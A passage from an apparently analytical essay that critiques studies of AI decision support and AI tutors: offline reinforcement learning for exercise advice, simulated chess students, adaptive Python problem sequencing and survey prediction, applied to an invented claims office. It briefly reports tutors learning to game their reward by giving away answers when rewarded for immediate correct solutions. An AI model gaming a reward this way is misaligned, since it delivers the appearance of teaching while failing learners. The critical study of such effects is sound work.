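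People who stop using a tool disappear from its logs, and they are often the people who disliked it. Suppose 80 of the 100 assessors in the answers group keep using the AI and rate their work 4.1 out of 5, while the other 20 stop using it and rate their work 3.1. The group's average is 3.9, but responses to a survey shown only inside the tool would average 4.1. If another ten unhappy assessors stopped using it, the average inside the tool might rise. As with the skill test, the office should survey everyone on its original list.

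Linking logs to test scores makes the data more useful but also more dangerous, since an employer could use them to decide whom to dismiss. Fan proposes rules for students that would suit an office with few changes. Under these rules, students can refuse without penalty, a research team holds the data instead of the teachers who grade them, the team deletes the data after a set time, and nobody uses the classifications to make important decisions about an individual. Researchers should also check whether the classifier makes more mistakes about people with disabilities or people working in a second language, since it is especially likely to misclassify their effort.

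These rules also protect the measurement. Yao cites research by Aaltonen and Stelmaszak on knowledge workers who knew their work left data behind and changed how they worked to shape those data. If assessors believe that asking for help will count against them, they may ask a chatbot at home instead, and independent work will appear to rise in the office's log. Requiring consent can also bias the sample, because people who agree to take part may be more confident than those who refuse. The office can estimate the size of this bias by comparing the two groups' scores on the first test, provided everyone takes it and the office reports the scores only as group averages.

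## Training an assistant to improve later skill

An office that can test skill could use the results to train its assistant to give the kind of help that leaves people better at the job. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with exercise advice, using reinforcement learning to choose the help each person got on each question. Their system reliably improved the decisions people made with the AI, but not their later performance without it.

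*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a later manuscript of the study, reports the same experiments and main results. Its title drops the mention of human-centric objectives, and it gives a different main reason for the weak results on learning. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reported in 2026 that *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* had published the study. The journal's text may differ from this manuscript.

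### The exercise task

Participants read a description of a fictional person and picked the better of two sets of exercises for that person. For example, Daniel is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, exercises little and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Participants could pick either pilates, tai chi and yoga or running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is better because it suits his goal of flexibility.

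A human movement expert on the research team chose the right answers. The better set was stronger on at least one of four concepts: exercise intensity, the person's goal, any medical condition and safety.

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI and made it recommend the worse set on about a quarter of the questions. Its explanations were always true. When it was right about Daniel, it pointed out that pilates supports flexibility. When it was wrong, it might point out that running would make him work as hard as he could, which doesn't help with flexibility.

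The system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both on request.

### The 64 states

Before each question, the system looked up five facts about the person and the question.

| Part of the state | Possible values | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for cognition | Low, high | Four questionnaire items |
| Concept | Intensity, goal, condition, safety | The question |
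| AI recommendation | Right, wrong | The answer key |
| Knowledge of this concept | Low, high | Share of earlier questions on it answered correctly, with a cut-off of 60% |
| Initial knowledge of the task | Low, high | Three questions without AI at the start, with a cut-off of 50% |

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues included it because earlier studies had found that people who score high engage more with information from an AI. The five parts give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

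The system in the third row received definitive information about whether the AI was wrong, which a real system wouldn't have. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Harvard SEAS says the system takes account of the AI's confidence, but a real AI can be confident and wrong.

The fourth row counts answers people gave with help, so someone who copied correct recommendations would appear to know the concept. Bayesian knowledge tracing has the same problem when it doesn't account for the AI's help.

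An employer could also misuse personality scores. Buçinca and colleagues warn of discrimination and argue that workers should decide which facts about them the system uses and what it optimises.

### The reward

The system earns this reward for each question:

*r* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wd*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they correctly answer a later question on the same concept without AI. Each is 0 otherwise. The weight *w* (λ in the paper) is the share of the reward that depends on the later answer.

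Buçinca and colleagues trained an accuracy policy with *w* = 0, a learning policy with *w* = 1 and a combined policy with *w* = 0.5. Under the combined policy, help earns 0.5 if it leads to a right answer now and a wrong one later, or the reverse.

The system can calculate *p* as soon as someone answers, but can calculate *d* only later. By then the person has received help on many other questions, so the system has to determine which help affected *d*. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

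### Crediting a later answer to earlier help

Buçinca and colleagues collected all their data before training began, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The software could therefore use later entries in each person's record, which showed how they did on the next test. Offline training also let the researchers inspect the policies before anyone used them.

In the data-collection study, 142 people each answered 33 questions on three of the four concepts. They began with a three-question test without AI, then twice completed a block of 12 questions with varied help followed by another three-question test without AI. Each test had one question per concept, and each block had four. Within a block, all four questions on a concept came with the same kind of help, which the researchers picked at random, choosing "nothing" less often than the others.

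Suppose someone saw explanations for all four safety questions in the first block and then answered the safety question on the next test correctly. The software sets *d* to 1 for all four explanations. If the person had seen two explanations and two recommendations, the software couldn't have determined from one test answer which had helped. Keeping the type of help constant within a block avoids this problem.

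But the trained policies chose the kind of help separately for each question, so someone might see an explanation for one safety question and nothing for the next. The training data show what happened after four explanations in a row, and they contain no blocks that mixed kinds of help on one concept. Explanations may work just as well when only some questions come with them, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

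Copying each test answer to four decisions also makes the dataset look larger than it is. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the blocks with varied help but gave only 852 test answers after those blocks.

The problem would be much harder in the invented claims office. An assessor who asks for answers 41 times a day makes about 2,460 requests in 12 weeks, and the office could learn almost nothing from one final test about which requests helped the assessor learn. To use this method, the office would need to give frequent short tests and, between them, assign each assessor one kind of help for each type of claim.

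### A level, not a gain

The reward depends on whether the person's later answer is right, not on whether the person has improved. If someone already understood exercise safety, any help they received gets *d* = 1.

For example, suppose one assessor scores 80% on tests both before and after using the AI, while another improves from 40% to 60%. The average later reward is 0.8 for the first assessor and 0.6 for the second, although only the second improved.

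This matters less than it may seem, because the system chooses which help to give, not whom to help. If two kinds of help go to equally skilled people, the kind that leads to higher later scores also leads to larger gains, because the people start with the same score.

Ensuring that the people being compared are equally skilled is difficult. The state includes two rough measures of knowledge, but it puts someone who got two of the three initial questions right in the same category as someone who got all three. Random assignment balances the remaining differences in a large sample, but not reliably in a small one. Subtracting the score on an earlier answer from the score on the later one might not help, since a single answer is a noisy measure of skill.

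Buçinca and colleagues did adjust for people's first test scores when they evaluated the finished policies, so the concern about levels and gains applies to how the software learned, not to the results of the two evaluations.

### One step of Q-learning

The training method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a value for each kind of help in each state. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from giving help *a* in state *s* and choosing the best help from then on. After each recorded decision, the software updates the value:

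*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α controls how far the value moves, and γ is the discount factor. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest value available in the next state.

Suppose the old value is 0, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the best next value is 0.5. The new value is

0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.1495

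The evidence from this decision suggests a value of 1.495, and the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Buçinca and colleagues went through the 142 records 200 times, reducing the learning rate with each pass. The finished policy chooses the help with the highest value in each state.

The accuracy policy used a discount factor of 0, so only the current answer counted. The learning policy used 0.99, but it did not need a high discount factor to account for the later test answer, because the software had already credited that answer to the current decision. The high factor instead added the test results credited to the questions that followed, many of which were about other concepts.

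These extra rewards can be large. If people get 60% of test questions right, a decision at the start of the 24 questions earns an average of 0.6 from its own test result, and the discounted rewards from the other 23 questions add about 12.3. An explanation about safety probably has little effect on most of those later rewards, so random variation in them could hide what the explanation taught. Buçinca and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 for the combined policy because a higher one would have given learning extra weight. They didn't evaluate a learning policy with a discount factor of 0, which would have been a useful comparison.

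### Thirteen observations each

With 64 states and four kinds of help, the table has 256 values to estimate. The study provided 142 × 24 = 3,408 decisions, or about 13 for each value.

The decisions were also unevenly spread. Half of the values (128) are for states in which the AI is wrong, but the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Those values had fewer than seven observations each on average.

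If the true chance of a correct answer is 60%, an average of 13 answers has a 95% margin of about 26 points either way. The margin on the difference between two kinds of help is about 37 points. These margins are for *p*, and those for *d* are wider because several observations can share one test answer.

Choosing the highest of four noisy values adds another problem. Suppose all four kinds of help lead to correct answers 60% of the time. With 13 observations of each, the kind that happened to do best would score about 74% on average, and the software would choose it even though it was no better than the others.

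Buçinca and colleagues planned for at least 139 people, based on a calculator for the sample size needed to detect the effect of a single treatment. They point out that this calculation doesn't cover learning a whole policy, and that no guidelines exist for choosing a sample size for that purpose.

A policy can still be good when many of its estimated values are wrong. Mistakes do little harm when two kinds of help are about equally good, and 13 observations may be enough to detect a very large difference, such as the effect on accuracy of showing people a wrong recommendation.

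### What the policies did

When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed an explanation, with or without a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually showed nothing to people with a high need for cognition, and it showed either nothing or the button to people with a low need for cognition.

Buçinca and colleagues looked into why the button was a good choice for the second group and found that people with a low need for cognition had pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was much like offering nothing. An office that gives assessors an optional explanation could find that the people it most wants to engage rarely look at it.

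The learning policy favoured explanations alone for people with a low need for cognition, while recommendations with explanations did well for people with a high need. To test whether this difference was due to chance, the researchers randomly reshuffled people between the two groups 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. Only 0.2% of the reshuffled datasets produced a larger difference. This is good evidence that the two groups' training data differed, but not that people would learn more under either policy.

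### Results for accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new people, mostly paid online workers. In the first experiment, 316 participants answered six questions without AI, 21 with whatever help their assigned policy chose, and six more without AI. In the second, 964 participants answered nine, 15 and nine questions in the same three stages. Both experiments compared the trained policies with a baseline that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. The second also included two more policies, one that always showed only an explanation and one that chose help at random.

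The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, by need for cognition (NFC).

| Experiment and policy | High NFC, with help | High NFC, later test | Low NFC, with help | Low NFC, later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Always answer | 67 | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| 1: Accuracy | 75 | 61 | 70 | 56 |
| 1: Learning | 66 | 61 | 68 | 66 |
| 2: Always answer | 69 | 63 | 67 | 58 |
| 2: Always explain | 69 | 62 | 70 | 66 |
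| 2: Random | 68 | 65 | 68 | 62 |
| 2: Accuracy | 75 | 63 | 77 | 62 |
| 2: Learning | 67 | 60 | 68 | 62 |
| 2: Combined | 72 | 64 | 73 | 62 |

The accuracy policy beat the always-answer baseline by 5 to 10 points in both groups and both experiments. The AI alone was right 71% of the time in the first experiment and 73% in the second. People using the accuracy policy did significantly better than the AI alone in two of the four comparisons.

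The result is convincing for these experiments, but it depends heavily on the policy having information about when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people who saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation chose the wrong set 63% of the time. People with a high need for cognition who worked alone were wrong only about 41% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that hiding the wrong recommendations, and changing nothing else, would raise this group's accuracy from 67% to about 73%, most of the way to the 75% they achieved.

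Because the task has only two options, a system with this information could do even better by recommending the other option whenever the AI is wrong. An assistant in a claims office would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, and its accuracy policy would be only as good as those estimates. Buçinca and colleagues cite two other studies that adapted AI help to the situation and also found that people and AI did better together.

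### Results for later skill

The learning policy never significantly beat the always-answer baseline on the later test. With the learning policy, people with a low need for cognition scored 2 points higher in the first experiment and 4 points higher in the second. People with a high need for cognition scored 2 points lower in the first and 3 points lower in the second.

Buçinca and colleagues predicted that their policies would do at least as well as the baseline, and they count these results as support. But an experiment can fail to find a difference between two policies that aren't equally good. In the second experiment, the estimated effect for people with a low need for cognition was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.54, which is consistent with anything from a small loss to a benefit that many employers would pay for.

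Roughly pooling the two experiments gives an effect of 0.14 standard deviations for people with a low need for cognition (−0.13 to 0.40) and −0.14 for those with a high need (−0.36 to 0.09). The policy may help the first group and harm the second, but both intervals include zero.

The learning policy beat the accuracy policy once. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition scored 66% on the later test with the learning policy and 56% with the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02). But people in the always-answer baseline scored 64%, so most of the gap reflects the accuracy group's low score. The researchers made this comparison four times, for two groups in two experiments, and a *p*-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In the second experiment, scores were 62% with both policies.

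Neither evaluation had a group that worked without AI throughout, so the results can't establish the skilling effect. The policies might all have slowed or all have helped people's learning compared with unaided practice. The final test also came within the same short session (the median participant finished the second experiment in about 14 minutes), so it didn't measure whether any learning lasted.

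### Why learning was hard to improve

In the first version of the paper, Buçinca and colleagues blame both a weak learning signal and a lack of help that reliably teaches. They also suggest that people had less practice in the second experiment and that the explanations left out part of what the task required. In the later manuscript, they put most of the blame on the lack of help that teaches. They keep the point about practice but drop the one about the explanations.

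The weak signal is a plausible explanation. The software had only 852 test answers to learn from, spread across many states. Choosing the best kind of help also probably improves learning much less than hiding a wrong recommendation improves accuracy. More training data would help, as would fewer states.

The first experiment measured each person's final skill with only six questions, which could explain some of the uncertainty in its results. Buçinca and colleagues used nine questions in the second experiment and recruited more people. If scores varied between people by about 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the learning and accuracy policies was about 7 points for people with a low need for cognition. An advantage of 10 points, like the one in the first experiment, should therefore have been visible, but it wasn't, so a short test can't be the whole explanation.

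The researchers cut the questions with help from 21 to 15 (from seven to five per concept) to make room for the extra test questions. They think this left people with too little opportunity to learn. But if learning grew in proportion to practice, five questions would produce about 70% of the effect of seven. People with a low need for cognition who always got explanations scored 8 points higher than the always-answer group after the same reduced practice, so five questions may have been enough for some learning.

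The apparent decline between the two experiments could also be due to chance alone. The estimate was about 10 points with a margin of error of roughly 9 in the first experiment, and about 0 with a margin of error of 7 in the second.

The most important explanation seems to be the lack of help that teaches. A policy can only choose among the kinds of help it has, so if none teaches much better than the others, even a perfect policy will achieve little. Buçinca and colleagues knew of only one kind found to improve learning in AI-assisted decisions, explanations alone, and only one study had tested it. In the second experiment, explanations alone again beat the always-answer baseline for people with a low need for cognition (*p* = 0.04). They had no such advantage for people with a high need, and a test comparing all six policies found no significant difference in learning for either group.

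The results don't establish the later manuscript's claim that the policies "learned the best available actions" for learning. Among people with a high need for cognition in the second experiment, the learning policy had the lowest average test score of all six policies, 5 points below random help. Among people with a low need for cognition, always showing explanations scored 4 points higher than the learning policy. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that the software had found the best option.

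The explanation that the later manuscript dropped is also worth testing. The task required people to weigh considerations, such as Daniel's goals and his preferences, against each other, but the AI's explanations stated single facts. Someone could learn that swimming helps build muscle and still not know what to recommend to a person who hates water. Similarly, an assistant that explains what an insurance policy excludes may not teach a claims assessor what to do when the evidence points both ways. A trial could randomly assign people to explanations with or without the trade-offs and compare their later scores.

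### Learning while being misled

Researchers had assumed that people follow bad AI advice because they don't think about it. If so, help that makes people think should teach them more and make them less likely to follow bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of questions people got wrong when the AI was wrong and they had some form of help. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition who always got explanations without recommendations learned more than those who always got both, but their overreliance was also higher, at 76% compared with 59%. In the first experiment, overreliance and later test scores had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.008).

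A likely reason is that the misleading explanations were true. Thinking carefully about the fact that running is intense may teach someone about running and also convince them, wrongly, to recommend it to Daniel.

The measure overstates the AI's influence, because people also make mistakes without it. If they would have been wrong 41% of the time on their own, a rate of 59% means the AI accounts for perhaps 18 percentage points. But this overstatement doesn't explain the difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

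For the claims office, the finding means that a higher score on solo decisions wouldn't show that assessors had become better at catching the AI's errors. High trust in the AI may be a warning sign that assessors will accept those errors. In the first experiment, among people with a low need for cognition, those who trusted the AI more were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong (*r* = 0.44).

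### Enjoyment and the claim about happiness

Buçinca and colleagues measured enjoyment with one item. After finishing everything, people rated their agreement with "I enjoyed this task" from 1 to 5. No policy's reward included this rating.

| Average enjoyment | High NFC, experiment 1 | Low NFC, experiment 1 | High NFC, experiment 2 | Low NFC, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 3.54 | 3.33 | 3.80 | 3.55 |
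| Accuracy | 3.62 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.67 |
| Learning | 3.35 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.40 |

No policy had a significant effect on enjoyment in either experiment. The learning policy had the lowest average enjoyment in three of the four columns, even counting the second experiment's other policies.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people can learn without enjoying a task less. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition who scored higher on the later test also tended to enjoy the task more (*r* = 0.17, *p* = 0.04). Scores and enjoyment were unrelated among people with a high need for cognition (*r* = −0.02). The researchers suggest that enjoyment motivated people to think harder, but people may equally have enjoyed the task because they were good at it. Enjoyment also accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores, and this was one of 24 correlations the researchers calculated.

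To test whether help that teaches more is less pleasant, a study has to randomly assign people to kinds of help that differ in how much they teach. A correlation between people can't show this. The best comparison here comes from people with a low need for cognition in the second experiment, some of whom always got explanations and others always got answers. The explanations group scored higher on the later test and rated their enjoyment at 3.63, against 3.55 for the answers group. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison in one short session.

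People's estimates of their own learning were no more reliable. In the first experiment, perceived learning correlated weakly with test scores among people with a low need for cognition (*r* = 0.19) and not at all among the others (*r* = −0.05). In the second experiment, there was no correlation in either group. People with a high need for cognition in that experiment thought they had learned significantly more with the accuracy policy (3.92 out of 5) than with the learning policy (3.47) or the always-answer baseline (3.56), although their test scores didn't differ significantly. They may have taken getting more answers right as a sign that they were learning.

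The system reliably improved only accuracy with the AI. The policy trained to improve learning never clearly beat the ordinary design, and no policy was designed to make the task more enjoyable. Gajos's remark to Harvard SEAS that engineers "can optimize for human happiness" therefore goes well beyond what these experiments showed.

Adding enjoyment to the reward would require changing the data collection as well as the formula. One rating per person at the end of the data-collection study would have provided only 142 numbers to estimate 256 values, and would not have shown which of the 24 decisions made the session pleasant or dull. The researchers would have needed to ask about enjoyment after each block or each kind of help, without the questions themselves making the session unpleasant.

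## Rewards from simulated learners and predicted answers

Buçinca and colleagues had only 852 test answers to train their software on what kind of help teaches people. Developers of AI tutors face the same shortage, so instead of the real outcome, they often train on a substitute that a computer can produce immediately. The substitute may be a simulated learner that responds to the tutor's help, a statistical model of a real learner's progress, or a model that predicts what someone would say in a survey.

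### Why developers use substitutes

Skill tests produce results late and yield little data for the effort. In the invented claims office, testing all 300 assessors means marking 6,000 decisions to get 300 scores, each reflecting 12 weeks of help. Reinforcement learning typically needs far more feedback. The chess tutor described below had a short training run of 20 steps, but by a rough count the software still scored about 9,000 explanations, far too many to follow each one with a skill test.

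Educational records are also sparse. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a large collection of essays by learners of English, but the median learner had written only three. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that cost, privacy and limited access to classrooms keep datasets small, and that the students a new kind of help is meant for often have the fewest records.

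In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 34 reported what learners later did or achieved, while 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way. Fourteen used simulated students. They describe a trade-off, with no fully satisfactory solution, between frequent rewards, which are easy to learn from but easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect learning more closely but are noisy.

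### A simulated chess player

Yang and colleagues built simulated students for chess, English writing and mathematics, and used the chess version to train a tutor. They wanted a simulator to make the same mistakes as a particular student and to change its answer when a tutor explained the mistake.

Training has two stages because no single player has enough data. In the first, a small language model learns from 100,000 records from 100 players on Lichess, a chess website. Four-fifths of the records pair a position with the move the player made. The rest contain a position, a poor move, a tutor's guidance and a corrected move. In the second, the model trains on 1,000 records from one player to produce a separate simulator of that player.

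On new positions, the personal simulators chose the player's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a program built to predict human chess moves, and 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted with a profile of the player. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is a little unfair, because the trained simulators received Maia2's list of likely moves and GPT-5.4 didn't.

After reading a tutor's guidance, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no real player read the guidance. Lichess doesn't record tutoring, so the researchers had language models write the guidance and used a chess engine's best move as the student's reply. The simulators were therefore trained to imitate a student who ends up with the right answer, while real students often misunderstand or ignore an explanation.

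Yang and colleagues defend this choice because they want to know whether a learner can move in the direction the help points, and because collecting real replies to every kind of guidance would be expensive. This is sensible, but the tutor's reward depends on how the simulator reacts to help, and nobody has checked that reaction against real people.

### Turning a chess move into a reward

Each round of training starts from a position in which a real player made a mistake. The tutor writes an explanation, the simulator reads it and picks a new move, and the software looks up how much better the new move is. The basic reward is

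*q* = tanh(*d* / 500)

where *d* is the improvement in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), capped at 1,500 in either direction. The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If the mistake left the player 300 centipawns behind and the new move leaves them 100 ahead, *d* is 400 and *q* is 0.66.

The StudentSim reward multiplies *q* by two further numbers between 0 and 1. One is high when the explanation follows a preferred teaching style, which the researchers set to Socratic, meaning that the tutor asks questions instead of stating the move. The other is high when the explanation describes the board correctly. Suppose the software is 80% sure that the style is Socratic and gives a weighted error probability of 0.1. The reward becomes

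0.66 × e^(−2 × 0.2) × e^(−3 × 0.1) = 0.66 × 0.67 × 0.74 = 0.33

Oddly, the formula's multipliers also shrink penalties, so the tutor is penalized less for an explanation that leads the simulator to a worse move if the explanation also misdescribes the board.

A more serious concern is that *q* measures assisted performance. The simulator chooses its new move in the same position, straight after reading the explanation, so a tutor can score well by giving away the answer. The personal simulators played the right move 99.6% of the time when guidance corrected the mistake directly, compared with 76% for Socratic guidance. The style multiplier pushes the tutor back towards questions, but the designers decided that questions are good teaching without any evidence from the simulated student.

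Other developers have had the same problem. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, also with simulated students, in which a tutor gave away more solutions when it was rewarded for problems the students solved right away. Stricter teaching reduced the number of problems solved in the short term.

The tutor's reward also used the first-stage simulator, which represents players in general, so this experiment didn't test whether simulating individuals makes a better tutor.

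### What chess players thought of the tutor

Yang and colleagues compared three tutors that started from the same model. One had no reinforcement learning, one was trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one was trained with the StudentSim reward. Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' explanations for 30 positions without knowing which tutor wrote each one. They produced 74 sets of ratings, each covering all three tutors.

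| Tutor | Explanations with no seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance, 1–5 | Personalisation, 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor ranked first on every measure. But its reward included multipliers for style and accuracy, and the GPT-5.4 reward didn't. The players judged personalisation for a student who likes Socratic teaching, the style the multiplier favoured. So the tutor's two largest advantages were in style and accuracy, which only the StudentSim reward directly included.

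The fairest comparison is quality of guidance, where the advantage is small, at 0.23 points over the GPT-5.4 tutor and 0.32 over the tutor without reinforcement learning. Among the three strongest players, the advantage was 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The 74 ratings also aren't independent, because they came from eight people who often rated the same positions.

Yang and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 couldn't have had similar multipliers, because theirs use the simulator's internal states and a closed commercial model doesn't expose its own. But a workaround seems possible, because they trained the style multiplier to copy a simple word-frequency classifier that could score any tutor's text. Adding that classifier to the GPT-5.4 reward, or removing the multipliers from the StudentSim reward, would have shown how much the simulated student itself contributed.

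The players rated explanations, and nobody tested whether a student's chess improved. The simulator couldn't have predicted improvement, because it models a single correction and not how people retain or forget what they learn. Yang and colleagues leave both to future work. The equivalent in the claims office would be a simulated assessor who corrects one flood claim after reading an explanation, which wouldn't show how well an assessor would handle the next one.

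Radmehr and colleagues note that language models drift away from the student they are supposed to imitate as a session goes on. They reduced the drift in two educational games by having the model plan a stretch of behaviour before choosing individual actions. With only three real examples of each type of student, however, their simulated students covered less of the range of real behaviour. The longest sessions had 185 actions, which an assessor who makes 41 requests a day would pass in the first week.

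### A model of a real learner's progress

A second approach uses real learners and estimates their progress from what they do. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. The software chooses whether the next practice problem should be easy, medium, hard or very hard, but not how the chatbot helps.

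Bayesian knowledge tracing was unsuitable here because it relies on right and wrong answers. Hardly any students got a problem right the first time, and all of them got it right eventually because they had to solve it before moving on. Chung and colleagues considered counting attempts instead, but some students resubmit their code after every trivial edit. The researchers therefore had a language model read each student's submissions and count only those that changed the program's logic, approach or function, ignoring edits such as correcting a typing error or adding a space.

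These "meaningful attempts" explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for all attempts, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The learner model describes each student's progress in a module with three numbers. Expected effort starts at *c*₁ + *c*₂ attempts and falls towards a floor of *c*₂, at a speed that depends on τ. After a problem of difficulty *a* (0 for easy, 3 for very hard), it becomes

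new effort = *c*₂ + (old effort − *c*₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + *a*))

For an invented student with *c*₁ = 4, *c*₂ = 2 and τ = 0.2, expected effort starts at 6. One medium problem lowers it to 4.6, and a second lowers it to 3.7. A single very hard problem at the start would also have lowered it to 3.7, because harder problems teach more in this model.

Nobody knows a student's three numbers in advance, so the software keeps a list of possible students, drawn from earlier data, with a probability for each. Suppose the list has two equally likely students. The first would need 4 meaningful attempts on average for the next problem, and the second would need 8. The real student needs 7. The researchers' formula for such counts, a Poisson distribution, gives 7 attempts a probability of 6% for the first student and 14% for the second. The probability that the real student resembles the second therefore rises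 from 50% to 70%.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

The software's reward depends on how well a problem's difficulty suits the student. The suitable difficulty depends on how much of the original gap between expected effort and the floor remains. It is easy while more than 60% remains, medium once the gap falls to 60%, hard at 40% and very hard at 20%. A problem of suitable difficulty earns 1, and the reward falls by 0.25 for each level away from that difficulty. The invented student has 41% of the gap left after two medium problems, so a third medium problem earns 1 and a hard one earns 0.75.

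To choose a problem, the software simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems each for every difficulty level and picks the level with the highest average total.

The reward therefore does not measure what anyone learned. Chung and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, using a pilot study and the theory that people learn best from problems just beyond their current ability. Only a test with real students can show whether the theory and the thresholds were right. If either was wrong, the software would optimize for the wrong difficulty.

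The software also needs a first guess about each student at the start of a module, so a separate model predicts whether the student is a fast or slow learner. Chung and colleagues evaluated this model with AUC, the ranking measure that Pinterest's team used, where random guessing scores 50%. Without information from the language model, AUC was 63.66%. Adding meaningful attempts and a score for the quality of students' chats with the tutor raised it to 72.44%.

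This gain is less certain than it looks when reported to two decimal places. It comes from 102 cases involving ten students in the pilot. When the model labeled each case as fast or slow, it got 71 right without the extra information and 73 with it. The correct labels were also estimates, which the researchers made by fitting their own learning curve to each student's record.

### The trial in ten schools

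The trial is much stronger evidence. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students in ten schools to the adaptive sequence or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot, which held back answers until students had made an effort. At the end, everyone took a written exam without digital devices.

Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and almost zero (0.008) for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year, which varies widely across countries and subjects.

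The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers excluded students who dropped out, students they suspected of cheating, and students whose programme wasn't comparable. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, so these exclusions are less worrying than the uneven ones in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment.

The result supports using a learner-model reward to improve unassisted skill, which Buçinca and colleagues' learning policy never clearly improved. But the trial doesn't measure a skilling effect, because both groups had AI. It also can't show how much each part of the system contributed. No group used software that counted ordinary attempts, so the evidence for counting meaningful ones comes from the pilot data and simulations. In those simulations, removing the language model's contribution to the first guess lowered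 the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

It is also unclear why the adaptive sequence worked. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues calculate that this extra engagement could explain the whole gain, but warn that the calculation doesn't prove causation. The adaptive group also got harder problems. The researchers doubt that difficulty alone explains the gain, but their evidence comes from 28 pilot students, too few to rule it out.

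### A tutor rewarded for good teaching technique

In Taipei, more time on the platform went with more learning, but engagement and learning don't always rise together. A Dutch system shows that a tutor's reward, students' engagement and their learning can be only loosely connected. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve engagement among high-school students on a commercial tutoring platform. Their software chooses one of 20 sets of instructions for the tutor, depending on the subject and topic.

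A language model reads each conversation and answers yes or no to 14 questions, such as whether the tutor built on what the student knew and whether the student showed curiosity. The reward is a weighted total of these answers, not a direct measure of engagement. Chang and colleagues based the weights on how strongly each feature correlated with human-labelled learning outcomes. They then checked whether students went on to practice exercises after the conversation. That is a more useful kind of engagement than a long session, but it still isn't evidence of skill.

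The trained system scored 0.694 with simulated students, compared with 0.647 for the platform's existing instructions. This advantage disappeared in a live test of 656 conversations with 359 real students, where the trained system scored 0.565 and the existing instructions scored 0.569.

| Version | Conversations followed by practice |
| --- | --- |
| Existing instructions | 19.6% |
| Trained system, always using its first choice | 19.1% |
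| Trained system, sometimes trying other choices | 28.1% |

The last improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the system ran in that mode only a fifth of the time. In longer conversations, the trained system also needed about three fewer turns, which could mean that students understood sooner or gave up sooner.

Conversations that led to practice did have slightly higher scores than the others (0.599 against 0.560). A score can therefore correlate with a good outcome across conversations, yet training software to raise the score may not improve that outcome. An office should test an assistant with real assessors before trusting a gain measured with simulated ones.

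### Predicting survey answers

Enjoyment needs a different substitute, because an answer key or chess engine can't measure it. Recommender systems offer a precedent. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at the company, wrote that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Most viewers never get or answer such a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone's ratings and uses the predictions to help choose recommendations. It checks the model against real answers kept out of the training data.

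None of the three tutors above was trained on learners' reported enjoyment or on predictions of it. The Dutch system comes closest because one of its 14 questions is about curiosity, but a language model answers it instead of the student.

The claims office could copy YouTube's method. Assessors would rate some of their days, a model would learn to predict the ratings from the interaction log, and the assistant would receive a reward for days with high predicted enjoyment. Before using this method, the office would need to confirm several things that the model's ordinary accuracy doesn't show.

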